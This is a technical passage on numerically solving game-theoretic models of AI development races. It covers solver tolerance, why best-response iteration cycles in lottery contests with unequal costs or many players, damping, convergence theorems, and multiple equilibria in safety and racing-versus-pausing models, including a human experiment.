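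At an exploitability of 0.025, as in the lottery example, the reported risk could be less than half the true figure or almost three times as high. Suppose a government wants to know whether a tax on compute would raise this risk from 1.1 to 1.2 per cent, and a researcher solves the model once without the tax and once with it. At a tolerance of 0.001, either answer may be off by 0.2 percentage points, so the computed effect of the tax could have the wrong sign. A solver often gets closer to the equilibrium than its tolerance requires, but its stopping rule guarantees only the tolerance.

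The slope is a much more sensitive measure here. If the laboratory spends a quarter of the best amount on safety, its payoff is only 0.01 below the maximum, but its risk doubles to 2.2 per cent. Another small unit of safety compute would then return about 7.8 times its cost, so checking the first-order condition reveals the error. In the lottery contest with spending of 0.15 and 0.25, company 1 would get back 1.56 for each extra unit it spent. But the slope can miss a gain from a bigger change. In the contest with r = 3, it is exactly zero at 0.75, although the player could gain 0.25 by quitting. A reported equilibrium therefore needs slopes close to zero wherever a player's choice is not at the edge of its range, and low exploitability computed from a search over each player's whole range, including quitting.

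## When best-response iteration does not converge

Best-response iteration can cycle forever even when a game has exactly one equilibrium and each player's payoff has a single peak. The lottery contest between two companies is such a game. The iteration converges in four rounds when the companies have equal costs, but never converges when one company's costs are a tenth of the other's.

### Why errors grow or shrink

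One round of the iteration is a map that takes a set of choices, one per player, and returns each player's best response to the others' choices. A Nash equilibrium is a fixed point of this map, a set of choices that it returns unchanged. Whether the iteration reaches a fixed point from nearby depends on whether repeated rounds shrink small errors.

Suppose two companies' best-response curves have slopes m₁ and m₂ at the equilibrium. If company 2's choice is off by a small amount e, company 1's reply is off by about m₁ × e, and company 2's next reply is off by about m₂ × m₁ × e. Each exchange of replies therefore multiplies the error by about m₁ × m₂. If this product is between −1 and 1, a small error dies out. If it is below −1 or above 1, the error grows, no matter how close to the equilibrium the solver starts. With two companies, the product is the same whether they move together or take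 turns.

With equal costs both slopes are zero at the equilibrium, and an error of e in one round becomes about −e² in the next.

### One company with lower costs

Now let company 1 pay 1 for each unit of effort and company 2 pay only 1/d, where d is greater than 1. One reason might be that company 2 gets its compute at a discount. Company 1's payoff is the same as before, but now

payoff of company 2 = x₂ / (x₁ + x₂) − x₂ / d

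The best responses are then:

- company 1 chooses √x₂ − x₂, or nothing if x₂ is 1 or more
- company 2 chooses √(d·x₁) − x₁, or nothing if x₁ is d or more

The best-response curves meet at one point where both companies make some effort, x₁ = d/(d + 1)² and x₂ = d²/(d + 1)², and this is the only equilibrium. For d = 10, x₁ = 0.083 and x₂ = 0.826. Each company then spends 0.083, and company 2 wins with probability 10/11.

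At this point the slopes are

m₁ = −(d − 1)/(2d) and m₂ = (d − 1)/2

and their product is −(d − 1)²/(4d). It falls below −1 when (d − 1)² exceeds 4d, which happens when d exceeds 3 + 2√2, or about 5.83. At that ratio the cheaper company wins about 85 per cent of the time.

For d = 10, the best-response slopes are −0.45 for company 1 and 4.5 for company 2. If company 1 raises its effort slightly, company 2 raises its own by 4.5 times as much, because the contest is now closer and extra effort is worth more to it. Company 1 responds to the stronger rival by cutting its effort. Company 2 then cuts its effort too, which leads company 1 to raise its own again. Each pair of responses roughly doubles the distance from the equilibrium.

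Starting from 0.1 each, with both companies moving at once, the iteration gives:

| Round | Company 1 | Company 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.216 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.049 | 1.254 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.649 |
| 4 | 0.157 | no best response |

Company 1 cuts its effort to zero in round 3 because its rival's effort has passed 1. Company 2 then has no best reply. Any positive effort wins outright, so a smaller positive effort is always better, but at exactly zero the chance of winning drops to one half and the payoff to 0.5.

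A program that still applies the formula √(d·x₁) − x₁ here will return zero. Both companies are then at zero in round 6, and the formulas keep them there. The solver reports convergence because the choices have stopped changing, even though either company could gain almost 0.5 with a tiny effort.

The usual repair is to let a company choose some very small effort, say 0.00001, when its rival makes none. With this rule the run above settles by round 6 into a loop of three rounds:

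| Round in the loop | Company 1 | Company 2 |
|---|---|---|
| first | 0 | 0.174 |
| second | 0.243 | 0.00001 |
| third | 0.003 | 1.316 |

After the third round the loop starts again. Averaging over the loop does not give the equilibrium, since company 2's average effort is 0.50 and its equilibrium effort is 0.83. Ghosh and Goldberg (2023), in *Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests*, report the same loop for companies that take turns, where it lasts six moves. The loop's length depends on the arbitrary small number from which company 2 restarts. If that number is 0.01 instead, the loop lasts twelve moves.

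### Where the thresholds lie

Economists had met this behaviour before, in a model of two firms that sell the same product to customers with a fixed budget. The price is then 1 divided by total output, so a firm's revenue equals its share of output, and the mathematics is that of the lottery contest. Tramontana, Gardini and Puu (2010), in *Global bifurcations in a piecewise-smooth Cournot duopoly game*, worked out what the undamped iteration does at each ratio of costs:

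| Cost ratio d | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| below 4 | reaches the equilibrium from any start where both efforts are positive and neither would make the other company quit |
| 4 to 5.83 | reaches it from nearby, but some other starts drive a company to zero |
| 5.83 to 6.25 | circles the equilibrium, first in regular cycles and then chaotically |
| above 6.25 | drives a company to zero from almost every start |

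The last threshold follows from the companies' best responses. Company 1's best response is never more than 0.25, and company 2's best response to 0.25 is √d/2 − 0.25. This exceeds 1, the level at which company 1 quits, exactly when d is above 6.25.

A solver can miss the equilibrium in the second row even though it is stable. With d = 5 and both companies starting at 0.5, company 2's first reply is 1.08 and company 1 then drops to zero. If the program returns zero as the reply to zero, it ends up alternating forever between a state where only company 2 makes an effort, of 0.69, and one where only company 1 does, of 0.14. Each effort is that company's equilibrium value, but the two never occur in the same state.

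Ghosh and Goldberg constructed cycles for ratios of 6.25 and above, and their simulations converged at every smaller ratio. The slope calculation shows, however, that iteration does not always converge at ratios between 5.83 and 6.25. At d = 6, the product of the slopes is −1.04. If company 1 starts at 0.15 and the companies take turns, company 1 ends up alternating between 0.250 and 0.013, and company 2 between 0.974 and 0.263. The drift away from the equilibrium (0.122 and 0.735) is slow, about 4 per cent per exchange at first, and the cycle takes about forty exchanges to settle, so a short run could easily look like convergence.

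### Smaller steps

The standard remedy is damping, with each company moving only a fraction λ of the way to its best response:

new choice = (1 − λ) × old choice + λ × best response

Agliari, Gardini and Puu (2006), in *Global Bifurcations in Duopoly When the Cournot Point Is Destabilized*, analysed this version of the two-firm game. Near the equilibrium, one damped round multiplies the size of an error by the square root of

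(1 − λ)² + λ² × (d − 1)² / (4d)

which is below 1 when λ is less than 8d/(d + 1)². The same expression gives the fastest step, 4d/(d + 1)², which is half the limit. With that step, each round multiplies the error by (d − 1)/(d + 1).

| Cost ratio d | Step size must be below | Fastest step | Rounds to cut an error a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | no limit | 0.75 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 35 |
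| 30 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 104 |
| 100 | 0.078 | 0.039 | 345 |

With d = 10 and λ = 0.5, the run that starts both companies at 0.1 spirals into the equilibrium, and near it the spiral narrows by about 13 per cent per round. Damping only one company can also be enough. If company 1 moves all the way to its best response each round, the formulas of Agliari and colleagues imply that the iteration is stable near the equilibrium as long as company 2 moves less than 4d/(d − 1)² of the way to its own, or 0.49 for d = 10.

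Jensen and colleagues claim that a large enough discount for one player makes a safe outcome almost certain. Testing this claim requires solving the game at very unequal costs, where best-response iteration needs the smallest steps.

A step size below the limit guarantees convergence only from starting points near the equilibrium. Agliari and colleagues found that, with λ = 0.5, a closed loop appears around the equilibrium at a cost ratio of about 13.76 and attracts most starting points. The equilibrium stays stable up to a ratio of about 13.93. Between these two ratios, a solver converges only if it starts close enough to the equilibrium, and otherwise it circles indefinitely. With a slightly different step size, 0.504, they found a ratio at which the stable equilibrium coexists with both a six-round cycle and a closed loop.

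They also point out that once the iteration is in the loop, lowering the cost ratio back below 13.93 is not enough to make it converge, because the loop persists down to 13.76. Researchers often solve a model for a series of parameter values, using each solution as the starting guess for the next. Here the result could depend on whether the parameter was rising or falling.

### More than two companies

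Return to equal costs, and let n identical companies compete. Each makes an effort of (n − 1)/n² in equilibrium, and each best response depends on the total effort of the others. Its slope at the equilibrium is −(n − 2)/(2(n − 1)). If all companies are off by the same e, the total effort of a company's rivals is off by (n − 1)e, and its reply is therefore off by

−(n − 2)/2 × e

With three companies, the error halves each round. With four, each round multiplies the error by −1, so it changes sign without shrinking, and with five or more it grows.

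The same difficulty arises in Cournot's classic market model, where each firm chooses how much to produce and the price falls linearly as total output rises. A firm's best response then has a slope of −1/2 in its rivals' total output, so the multiplier for n firms is −(n − 1)/2. Theocharis pointed out in 1960 that three firms would therefore oscillate for ever and four or more would move ever further from the equilibrium. Puu (2008), in *On the stability of Cournot equilibrium when the number of competitors increases*, notes that the Swedish economist Palander had made the same argument about twenty years earlier.

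| Number of players | Multiplier, linear Cournot | Multiplier, lottery contest | Step size limit, lottery contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | none |
| 3 | −1 | −0.5 | none |
| 4 | −1.5 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | −2 | −1.5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | −4.5 | −4 | 0.4 |

The last column is 4/n. Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg (2024) show in *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* that for any step larger than 4/n, the identical companies can fall into a two-round cycle, with every company too low in one round and too high in the next.

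All of this assumes that the players move at once, as they do in the solver of Jensen and colleagues. Taking turns gives a very different result. Six identical companies have an equilibrium effort of 0.139. Starting from 0.130 each, the two methods give:

| Round | All move at once | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.156 | 0.132 to 0.156 |
| 2 | 0.103 | 0.135 to 0.143 |
| 3 | 0.203 | 0.137 to 0.141 |
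| 4 | 0 | 0.138 to 0.140 |

When the companies move together, each one fills the whole gap that it sees, and the six of them overfill it. When they take turns, the second company sees what the first has already done. Ghosh and Goldberg's analysis explains why this works for any number of identical companies. With costs of 1 per unit, every company's best response minimises the same function of everybody's efforts,

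(x₁ + … + xₙ)³ / 3 − (the sum of xᵢ × xⱼ over all pairs)

so each single move goes downhill on a landscape that all the companies share. No such function exists once costs differ. With two unequal companies, taking turns leaves the threshold at 5.83.

### Why a race model may be better behaved

The lottery contest counts effort in full, so that doubling it doubles a company's weight in the contest. In the race model of Jensen and colleagues, performance grows with compute raised to a power β, and β is usually below 1. Leaving out the safety half of that model, one can repeat the slope calculation with x^β in place of x. Two results follow:

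- For two companies with unequal costs, the undamped iteration is stable near the equilibrium if β times the gap between their chances of winning is below 0.707.
- For n identical companies that move at once, it is stable if β × (n − 2)/n is below 0.5.

With β = 0.5, as in the worked examples for that model, both conditions always hold, no matter how unequal the two companies are or how many identical companies compete. This may partly explain why Jensen and colleagues found that their iteration worked quite well in practice. With β = 0.8, the iteration would fail for six or more identical players, or for two players when the favourite's chance of winning exceeded 94 per cent. Good results from a solver at one set of parameter values are therefore weak evidence that it will work at another. The safety terms, which these two conditions ignore, could shift the limits either way.

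### What theorists have proved about contests

For identical players with constant unit costs, Ghosh and Goldberg prove that the iteration converges when one player moves at a time. With two players, the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each move. With three or more, they assume that the next player to move is chosen at random, that everyone except the last mover always has some chance of being chosen, and that no player's chance reaches one half. If each player is equally likely to move, the number of moves needed to get close to the equilibrium grows slightly faster than the number of players.

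*Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs*, a sequel by Ghosh alone, extends this to identical players whose unit costs rise with effort. These players can move in any order, provided each keeps getting a turn. The sequel also contains a cycle between unequal players in which nobody's effort is ever zero. Ghosh and Goldberg's cycles all pass through zero, so one could object that they rely on the artificial rule for replying to no effort. That objection doesn't apply to this cycle or to the one at d = 6.

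Elkind and colleagues then showed that unequal players do reach the equilibrium if they move smoothly. In their main model, each player shifts continuously towards its current best response, at a speed proportional to its distance from that response. Their proof tracks the sum of all players' regrets, which Martin and Sandholm call exploitability. Once at least two players are making some effort, this sum falls at least as fast as e^(−t), where t is time. The result holds for any number of players and any costs that rise in proportion to effort or faster. A change of variable extends it to contests where effort x counts as x^r, with r no greater than 1.

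Computers cannot take infinitely small steps, so Elkind and colleagues also studied small finite ones. They prove convergence if every player must make some minimum effort, but the step size their proof guarantees shrinks with the cube of that minimum. This guarantee is very cautious compared with the limits calculated from the slopes, such as 0.66 for d = 10, but some dependence on the cost ratio is unavoidable. In their simulations, which start each player at 0.1, the largest workable step shrinks in inverse proportion to d, as the formula 8d/(d + 1)² also implies for large d. One run with d = 16 and λ = 0.5 repeats every six rounds, and company 1's effort ranges from 0.022 to 0.105 around an equilibrium value of 0.055.

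Fictitious play also has a convergence proof. Each player replies to the average of its rivals' past choices instead of their latest ones, so the average behaves like a damped iteration with steps of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Elkind and colleagues prove that, again with a minimum effort, the iteration converges for any sequence of steps that shrink towards zero and whose sum has no upper limit. The second condition excludes steps that shrink too quickly, such as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, because the players could stop before reaching the equilibrium. Elkind and colleagues leave open whether small steps always converge without a minimum effort.

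### Why no iteration works for every game

These theorems use the special structure of contests. For games in general, several results rule out any equally simple guarantee.

In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) study rules by which players adjust their choices over time. A rule is uncoupled if each player's adjustment depends on everybody's current choices and that player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Best-response iteration is uncoupled, with or without damping. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that no uncoupled rule reaches the equilibrium in every game that has exactly one. Their proof covers smooth rules in continuous time, without randomness or memory.

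Their first example shows why. Two players each choose a point in a disc, and near the centre each wants to be twice as far out as the other, in the same direction. The only equilibrium has both at the centre. Under an uncoupled rule, player 1 must behave as it would in a game where player 2 had a fixed favourite point and stayed there. There, player 1 has to end up twice as far out as player 2, or the rule would fail to reach equilibrium. The same applies to player 2, so in the original game each player heads for twice the other's distance, and both move away from the centre.

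A researcher can get around this theorem because a solver can use every player's payoffs and doesn't have to imitate players who don't know one another's. For the contest with d = 10, a program can solve the two first-order conditions together and get 0.083 and 0.826.

A later theorem also covers rules that use everybody's payoffs. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) studies a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop, and proves that no continuous rule without randomness or memory converges to exactly these equilibria from every starting point. Convergence here also requires that the players cannot cycle even with the help of arbitrarily small nudges, such as rounding errors. For approximate equilibria, with payoffs between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of up to about 0.09, the result holds for a whole region of games around this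 one.

The exact version relies on a coincidence among the payoffs, called degeneracy, that almost no games have. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) prove in *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity* that every non-degenerate game has a rule that always reaches an equilibrium. Their simplest rule picks an equilibrium and moves straight towards it, slowing down near any other, so a solver can follow it only if it already has an equilibrium. They also define three families of convergent rules and show that a fast way to compute any of these families, for all games, would contradict widely held beliefs in complexity theory about which problems computers can solve in reasonable time. They conjecture that the same is true of every convergent rule, but show that the usual style of proof is unlikely to settle the question.

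Milionis and Biggar and their colleagues study games in which players choose from a finite list of options and may randomise, while race models mostly let players choose quantities. A particular family of models can still have a reliable solver despite these theorems, as the contest results show. But the theorems mean that a researcher cannot assume the method will converge on a new model because it worked on an old one.

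### What a failure to converge can mean

A solver may cycle because its algorithm is poor, because the game has no pure equilibrium, or because the game is unstable in a way that real players would also experience. Each cause calls for a different response.

In the examples above, the iteration most likely fails because the algorithm is poor. Taking smaller steps, changing the order of moves or solving the equations directly will find a candidate equilibrium, and a search over each player's whole range will confirm that no player can gain by deviating from it. The failure to converge is then not evidence about AI companies.

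If the game has no pure equilibrium, as in the more decisive contests of the previous section, changing the algorithm will not help, and damping can hide the problem. In the contest with r = 3, each player's best response is 0.667 when the rival's effort is just below 0.529, and zero when it is just above. If two identical players start at the same effort and move 0.1% of the way toward their best responses each round, they drift to 0.529 and hover there, since both move down above that value and up below it. Their efforts then change by at most about 0.0005 per round, so a solver with a threshold of 0.001 would stop and report an equilibrium. Yet each player has a payoff of −0.029 and would do better to exert no effort. A sign of this failure is that best responses keep jumping between distant values while efforts barely change.

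Non-convergence may reflect real instability. Ghosh and Goldberg argue that an equilibrium is a more plausible forecast if players can reach it by simple, self-interested adjustment, without working out one another's reasoning in advance. If so, a failure of such adjustment should count against the forecast. The mechanism in the contest with d = 10 could also plausibly occur between real rivals. A strong company sees a weaker one closing in and escalates, the weaker one gives up, the strong one cuts back, and the race reopens. Large investments are lumpy, and a laboratory that commits to a data centre years ahead cannot adjust in small steps.

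However, the cycles require very short-sighted players. Each company assumes in every round that its rival will repeat its last move, although the rival never does. A company that noticed the pattern would stop replying this way. *On the stability of the Cournot equilibrium* (2011), a working paper from the University of Amsterdam, lets firms choose between this naive rule and better-informed ones, and treats Theocharis's threshold of three firms as a special case. *Local stability of the Cournot solution with increasing heterogeneous competitors* (2015) reports that, when firms follow different decision rules, adding competitors may widen the range of parameters in which the equilibrium is stable.

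Convergence also depends on costs. Puu traces the paradox of the unstable crowded market to the assumption that a firm can expand without limit at a constant unit cost, so each new firm adds unlimited potential output. When Puu gives each firm a capacity limit that shrinks as the number of firms grows, the instability disappears. AI developers face limits of this kind in chips and electricity, which weakens the case for treating a solver's cycles as a forecast.

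Convergence also depends on how fast players adjust. Elkind and colleagues observe that a Bitcoin miner who sees an opportunity buys equipment gradually, so rivals can react before the change is complete, and that this smooth adjustment leads to the equilibrium. They add that convergence can fail if the players' relative speeds vary arbitrarily over time, because players who take turns standing still reproduce the cycles of the step-by-step version.

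Whether a race is unstable therefore depends on how quickly each developer reacts, how far ahead it commits and what it expects of its rivals. A model in which everyone chooses once, at the same time, includes none of these. Whoever writes the solver chooses the step size and the order of moves, and these choices can change the result: with d = 10, the iteration cycles endlessly when λ = 1 but converges when λ = 0.5. A researcher who wants to warn a government about boom and bust in AI spending needs a model with explicit timing and evidence on how companies have adjusted to one another.

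## Models with more than one equilibrium

A solver may converge to a true Nash equilibrium, with zero exploitability, in a game that has other equilibria. The tests described so far cannot detect the others because each test checks one set of choices at a time. Suppose a race model has one equilibrium where developers are careful and another where they are reckless. A researcher who knows of only one might wrongly tell a government that the outcome is settled.

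### How a second equilibrium arises

Several equilibria usually arise when players' choices reinforce one another. If everyone else drives on the left, driving on the left is best, and the same is true of the right, so both customs are equilibria. Safety precautions can also reinforce one another. In the base case of the model by Jensen and colleagues, a laboratory's precautions are worth little if its rival is almost certain to cause a disaster, and much more if the rival is careful.

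When two players each choose one quantity, the slopes of their best-response curves can show whether the game has more than one equilibrium. Suppose player 1 chooses x, player 2 responds to it, and player 1 responds to that response. The choice x is part of an equilibrium if this round trip returns it unchanged. The round trip multiplies a small change in x by the product of the two slopes, the same product that determined whether the solver converged in the previous section. If the product is below 1 everywhere, the game has at most one equilibrium. If it is above 1 at an equilibrium, a round trip that starts slightly above that equilibrium ends higher than it started. When the range of choices is bounded and the curves have no jumps, this cannot continue all the way to the top of the range, so there must be another equilibrium above the first and, by the same argument, one below.

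### When there can be only one

The best-known general result comes from Rosen's *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (1965) and has two parts with different premises.

The first guarantees a pure equilibrium under the premises of the classical theorem described earlier, except that each payoff must be concave in the player's own choice, not just single-peaked.

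Concavity in each player's own choice does not guarantee a unique equilibrium, so Rosen also requires a condition called diagonal strict concavity. Each player is given a fixed positive weight. For any two different sets of choices, the change in each player's choice is multiplied by the change in the slope of its payoff and by its weight, and the sum over all players must be negative. Roughly, each player's own choice must affect the slope of its payoff more than the other players' choices do. The game has at most one equilibrium if some set of weights satisfies this condition and no player's choice restricts what another may choose.

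Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan (2016), in *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium*, restate Rosen's theorem and the test that researchers normally use to verify it, which works with second derivatives. For two players who each choose one quantity, with equal weights, the test requires that at every point

- each payoff bends downwards in the player's own choice, and
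- 4 × a₁ × a₂ is greater than (c₁ + c₂)²

where aᵢ is the second derivative of player i's payoff in its own choice, and cᵢ measures how the slope of player i's payoff changes with the rival's choice.

Passing the test proves that there is only one equilibrium, but a model that fails may also have only one. Altman and colleagues show that the two-player lottery contest fails for every set of weights, at points where only one player spends anything, although it has exactly one equilibrium. They could not establish whether Rosen's underlying condition holds there. They also propose a broader condition, in which each player's choice is first divided by a function of all players' choices. They use it to prove uniqueness for contests in which a player's payoff is an increasing, concave and smooth function of its share of total spending, minus what it spent.

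Contests with convex costs have a more direct argument. It needs three premises: a player's chance of winning equals its share of total effort, the prize is fixed, and each extra unit of effort costs at least as much as the one before. Let X be the total effort and w a player's share of it. Any player who makes an effort in equilibrium satisfies

(1 − w) / X = marginal cost of effort at w × X

If X rises, the left side falls and the right side does not, so a player's share w must fall for the two sides to stay equal. Since this holds for every active player, the shares can add up to 1 at only one value of X, which determines everyone's effort. The argument extends to effort that counts less than proportionally, as x^r with r below 1, because measuring effort in units of x^r gives a lottery contest whose costs are still convex.

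The race model of Jensen and colleagues violates the second premise. Its prize has value only if no disaster happens, which depends on what the rivals spend on safety, so a unique equilibrium in ordinary contests does not imply one in this model.

### A safety game with a policy lever

Two laboratories each choose a safety level between 0 and 1. If the rival chooses s, a laboratory's best response is

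1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (s − 0.5 + t)))

This is an S-shaped curve. A laboratory is reckless if its rival is reckless and careful if its rival is careful, and the switch happens over a fairly narrow range of the rival's safety. The number t represents the strength of a policy, such as a subsidy for safety work. Raising t by 0.1 changes a laboratory's reply exactly as much as a 0.1 increase in its rival's safety would.

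Both laboratories must choose the same level in equilibrium. The reply curve rises, so if one laboratory chose a higher level than the other, the other's reply would have to be higher still, which is a contradiction. At t = 0, the model has three equilibria, with both laboratories at 0.007, 0.5 or 0.993.

The slope of the curve at an equilibrium s is 10 × s × (1 − s). This is 0.07 at each of the outer equilibria, so best-response iteration converges to them very quickly. At 0.5 the slope is 2.5, and iteration moves away. If both laboratories start at 0.45, their next choices are 0.378, 0.227, 0.061 and 0.012. If they start at 0.55, their choices rise to 0.993 in the same way. Damping does not help the solver reach the middle equilibrium, because a step of size λ still multiplies an error there by 1 + 1.5λ. The solver finds it only if it starts at exactly 0.5.

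One payoff that produces this best response is

u₁ = 10 × s₁ × (s₂ − 0.5 + t) − s₁ ln s₁ − (1 − s₁) ln(1 − s₁)

for laboratory 1, and the same with the names exchanged for laboratory 2. This payoff is strictly concave in s₁, so every best response is a single point and every local equilibrium is a true one. Rosen's existence result applies, but the uniqueness test fails. When both laboratories choose 0.5, a₁ and a₂ are −4 and c₁ and c₂ are 10, so 64 would have to exceed 400. If the steepness of the curve were 3 instead of 10, the test would compare 64 with 36, and the game would have one equilibrium for every t.

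Now suppose a researcher wants to know what the lever does, and solves the game for a series of values of t, starting each search from the last answer. The direction of the series decides the result:

| Lever t | Safety when t is raised step by step | Safety when t is lowered step by step |
|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| −0.18 | 0.001 | 0.902 |
| −0.10 | 0.003 | 0.978 |
| 0 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
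| 0.10 | 0.022 | 0.997 |
| 0.18 | 0.098 | 0.999 |
| 0.20 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

As t increases, the low equilibrium rises and the middle one falls until they merge at s = 0.113 and t = 0.181, where the slope of the curve is exactly 1. Above that value of t, only the high equilibrium exists, and the solver jumps to it. When t decreases, the high equilibrium disappears in the same way at t = −0.181.

Every entry in the table is an exact equilibrium, but the computed gain from raising t from 0 to 0.2 is 0.99 on the rising series and 0.006 on the falling one. A researcher who restarts from 0.5 at every value of t gets a third result, with the jump at t = 0. Each of the three jumps would look like a tipping point in a chart, but its position depends only on the starting guess.

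The solver is also least reliable near the jump. At t = 0.1815 the low equilibrium has just vanished, but when safety is near 0.11, a round of best responses raises it by only about 0.0005. A solver that approaches from below and stops once its steps are shorter than 0.001 will halt near 0.10, at a point that is no longer an equilibrium.

### Racing and restraint in the same model

In September 2026, Fudenberg and Koh proved that racing and restraint can both be equilibria in a model of two firms developing AI over time. Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment, and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster can strike only while the more capable firm is above the threshold, at a rate that stays the same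 or rises as the firm gets further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Until then, a firm with capability A₁ whose rival has capability A₂ earns profit at the rate exp(αA₁ − βA₂), where α is greater than β. A firm's own progress therefore raises its profit more than equal progress by its rival lowers it. Development has no direct cost, and firms discount the future at rate r.

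Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. Under racing, both firms develop at full speed whatever happens. Under pacing, two firms that are level with each other and with the safety threshold advance as fast as the threshold. If one firm is behind the other, it races to catch up, while the leader picks the best moment to wait for it. Fudenberg and Koh look for Markov perfect equilibria, in which each firm's behaviour depends only on the current capabilities and threshold, and is a best response to the other firm's behaviour in every possible situation.

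The result depends on the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly as much as it is worth under the actual, changing risk:

| Effective hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| below (1 − g)(α − β) | yes | no, firms cannot pace for ever |
| between the two cutoffs | yes | yes |
| above (1 − g)α | no | yes |

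The cutoffs are easiest to follow when the hazard is a constant λ above the threshold. If both firms slow from full speed to g, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β) and both escape the hazard, so joint pacing beats joint racing when λ is larger than that. A leader who slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival does not slow down too. Racing therefore remains the best reply to a racing rival until λ reaches (1 − g)α. The gap between the cutoffs, (1 − g)β, exists only because one firm's progress hurts the other, and it is widest when that harm is large and safety research is slow.

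One of their numerical examples has α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9. Relative to a firm's current profit, pacing from the threshold is worth 0.40 and racing 0.345. Both firms would prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down. A leader that waits on the threshold for a rival committed to racing gets 0.3396, slightly less than if it had raced at once.

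If firms may also react to the whole history of play, the set of equilibria grows. For a constant hazard in the middle range and sufficiently patient firms, Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which the firms take turns at risky development and both get a higher payoff than from pacing. Fudenberg and Koh also prove that perpetual racing is the only equilibrium outcome from a tie on the threshold, but only when the hazard is below the lower cutoff and the firms discount the future heavily enough.

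Raising the hazard, speeding up safety research or making the firms more patient never shrinks the range where pacing is an equilibrium or widens the range where racing is one. However, if the risk grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, a racing equilibrium can exist even when safety research advances almost as fast as a racing firm. A government that funded safety research because of this model would make pacing an equilibrium in more cases, but firms might still race.

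These results are proved, so they don't depend on a solver's starting guess. But if a program ran best-response iteration on the same model in the middle range, starting with both firms racing, it would stop immediately and report a race.

### States that can pause or race

Models of rivalry between states have the same two cutoffs. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose between pausing the development of superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, and racing towards it with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. For each state, they compute how bad losing control of the AI must be for it to prefer pausing when the other pauses, and how bad for it to prefer pausing even when the other races. When the harm lies between these two values for both states, a region they call Trust, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both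 stable. They acknowledge that the analysis identifies stable outcomes and does not predict what the other player will do.

A blog post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), describes a game with two equilibria that is small enough to solve by hand. Each of two states gets W if it wins the race, −W if it loses, and −D if there is a catastrophe. Whoever builds superintelligence causes a catastrophe with probability q, and if both race, each is equally likely to get there first. If neither builds it, both get 0. A state that races alone has an expected payoff of (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative once q exceeds W/(W + D). Above that value, pausing is the best reply to pausing. But racing is still the best reply to racing for any q below 1, since a state that pauses while its rival builds faces the same risk of catastrophe and loses the race if no catastrophe occurs. If D is nine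 times W, both states racing and both states pausing are equilibria whenever q is above 10 per cent and below 100 per cent.

### What people did in an idealised race

The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, published in July 2026, tests this kind of situation with people. Two participants each play a company. In each round, Safe development moves a company one step forward and Unsafe development moves it one and a half. Unsafe also earns more in each round, whatever the other company does. From the fifth round on, the race ends after each round with probability 0.2, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company that is ahead at the end wins 100 points, or each wins 50 if they tie. A winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything it has earned. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which it chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk p that the experimenters set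 at 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9.

We start with only two strategies, always Safe and always Unsafe. The table shows a player's expected points and, in the last column, the share of people's choices from the second round on that were Unsafe.

| Maximum risk p | Both Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe | People's Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 64.0% |
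| 0.6 | 59 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 55.8% |
| 0.9 | 59 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 56.4% |

Both players choosing Safe is an equilibrium if 59 is at least 121.6 × (1 − p), which requires p to be at least 0.515. Both choosing Unsafe is an equilibrium if 68 × (1 − p) is at least 5.4, which requires p to be at most 0.921. Between these values of p, the game has both equilibria.

The number of equilibria depends on which strategies the model allows. Fernández Domingos and Han add two that copy the opponent's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Always Safe is then not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. Against a player who always plays Safe, a copier that starts with Unsafe gains half a step in the first round, plays Safe from then on and wins with hardly any risk of a setback. At p = 0.6, the only equilibria left are those with Unsafe play throughout. At p = 0.9, the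 only equilibrium is for both players to start with Safe and copy. A modeller who allowed only the two simple strategies would have reported two equilibria at each of these levels.

The 338 participants in the analysis chose Unsafe more than half the time, but not always, at every risk level. They chose it significantly more often at p = 0.1 than at 0.6 or 0.9. There was no detectable difference between 0.6 and 0.9, even though the four-strategy model's prediction changes from Unsafe throughout to Safe throughout between those levels. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured with a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices.

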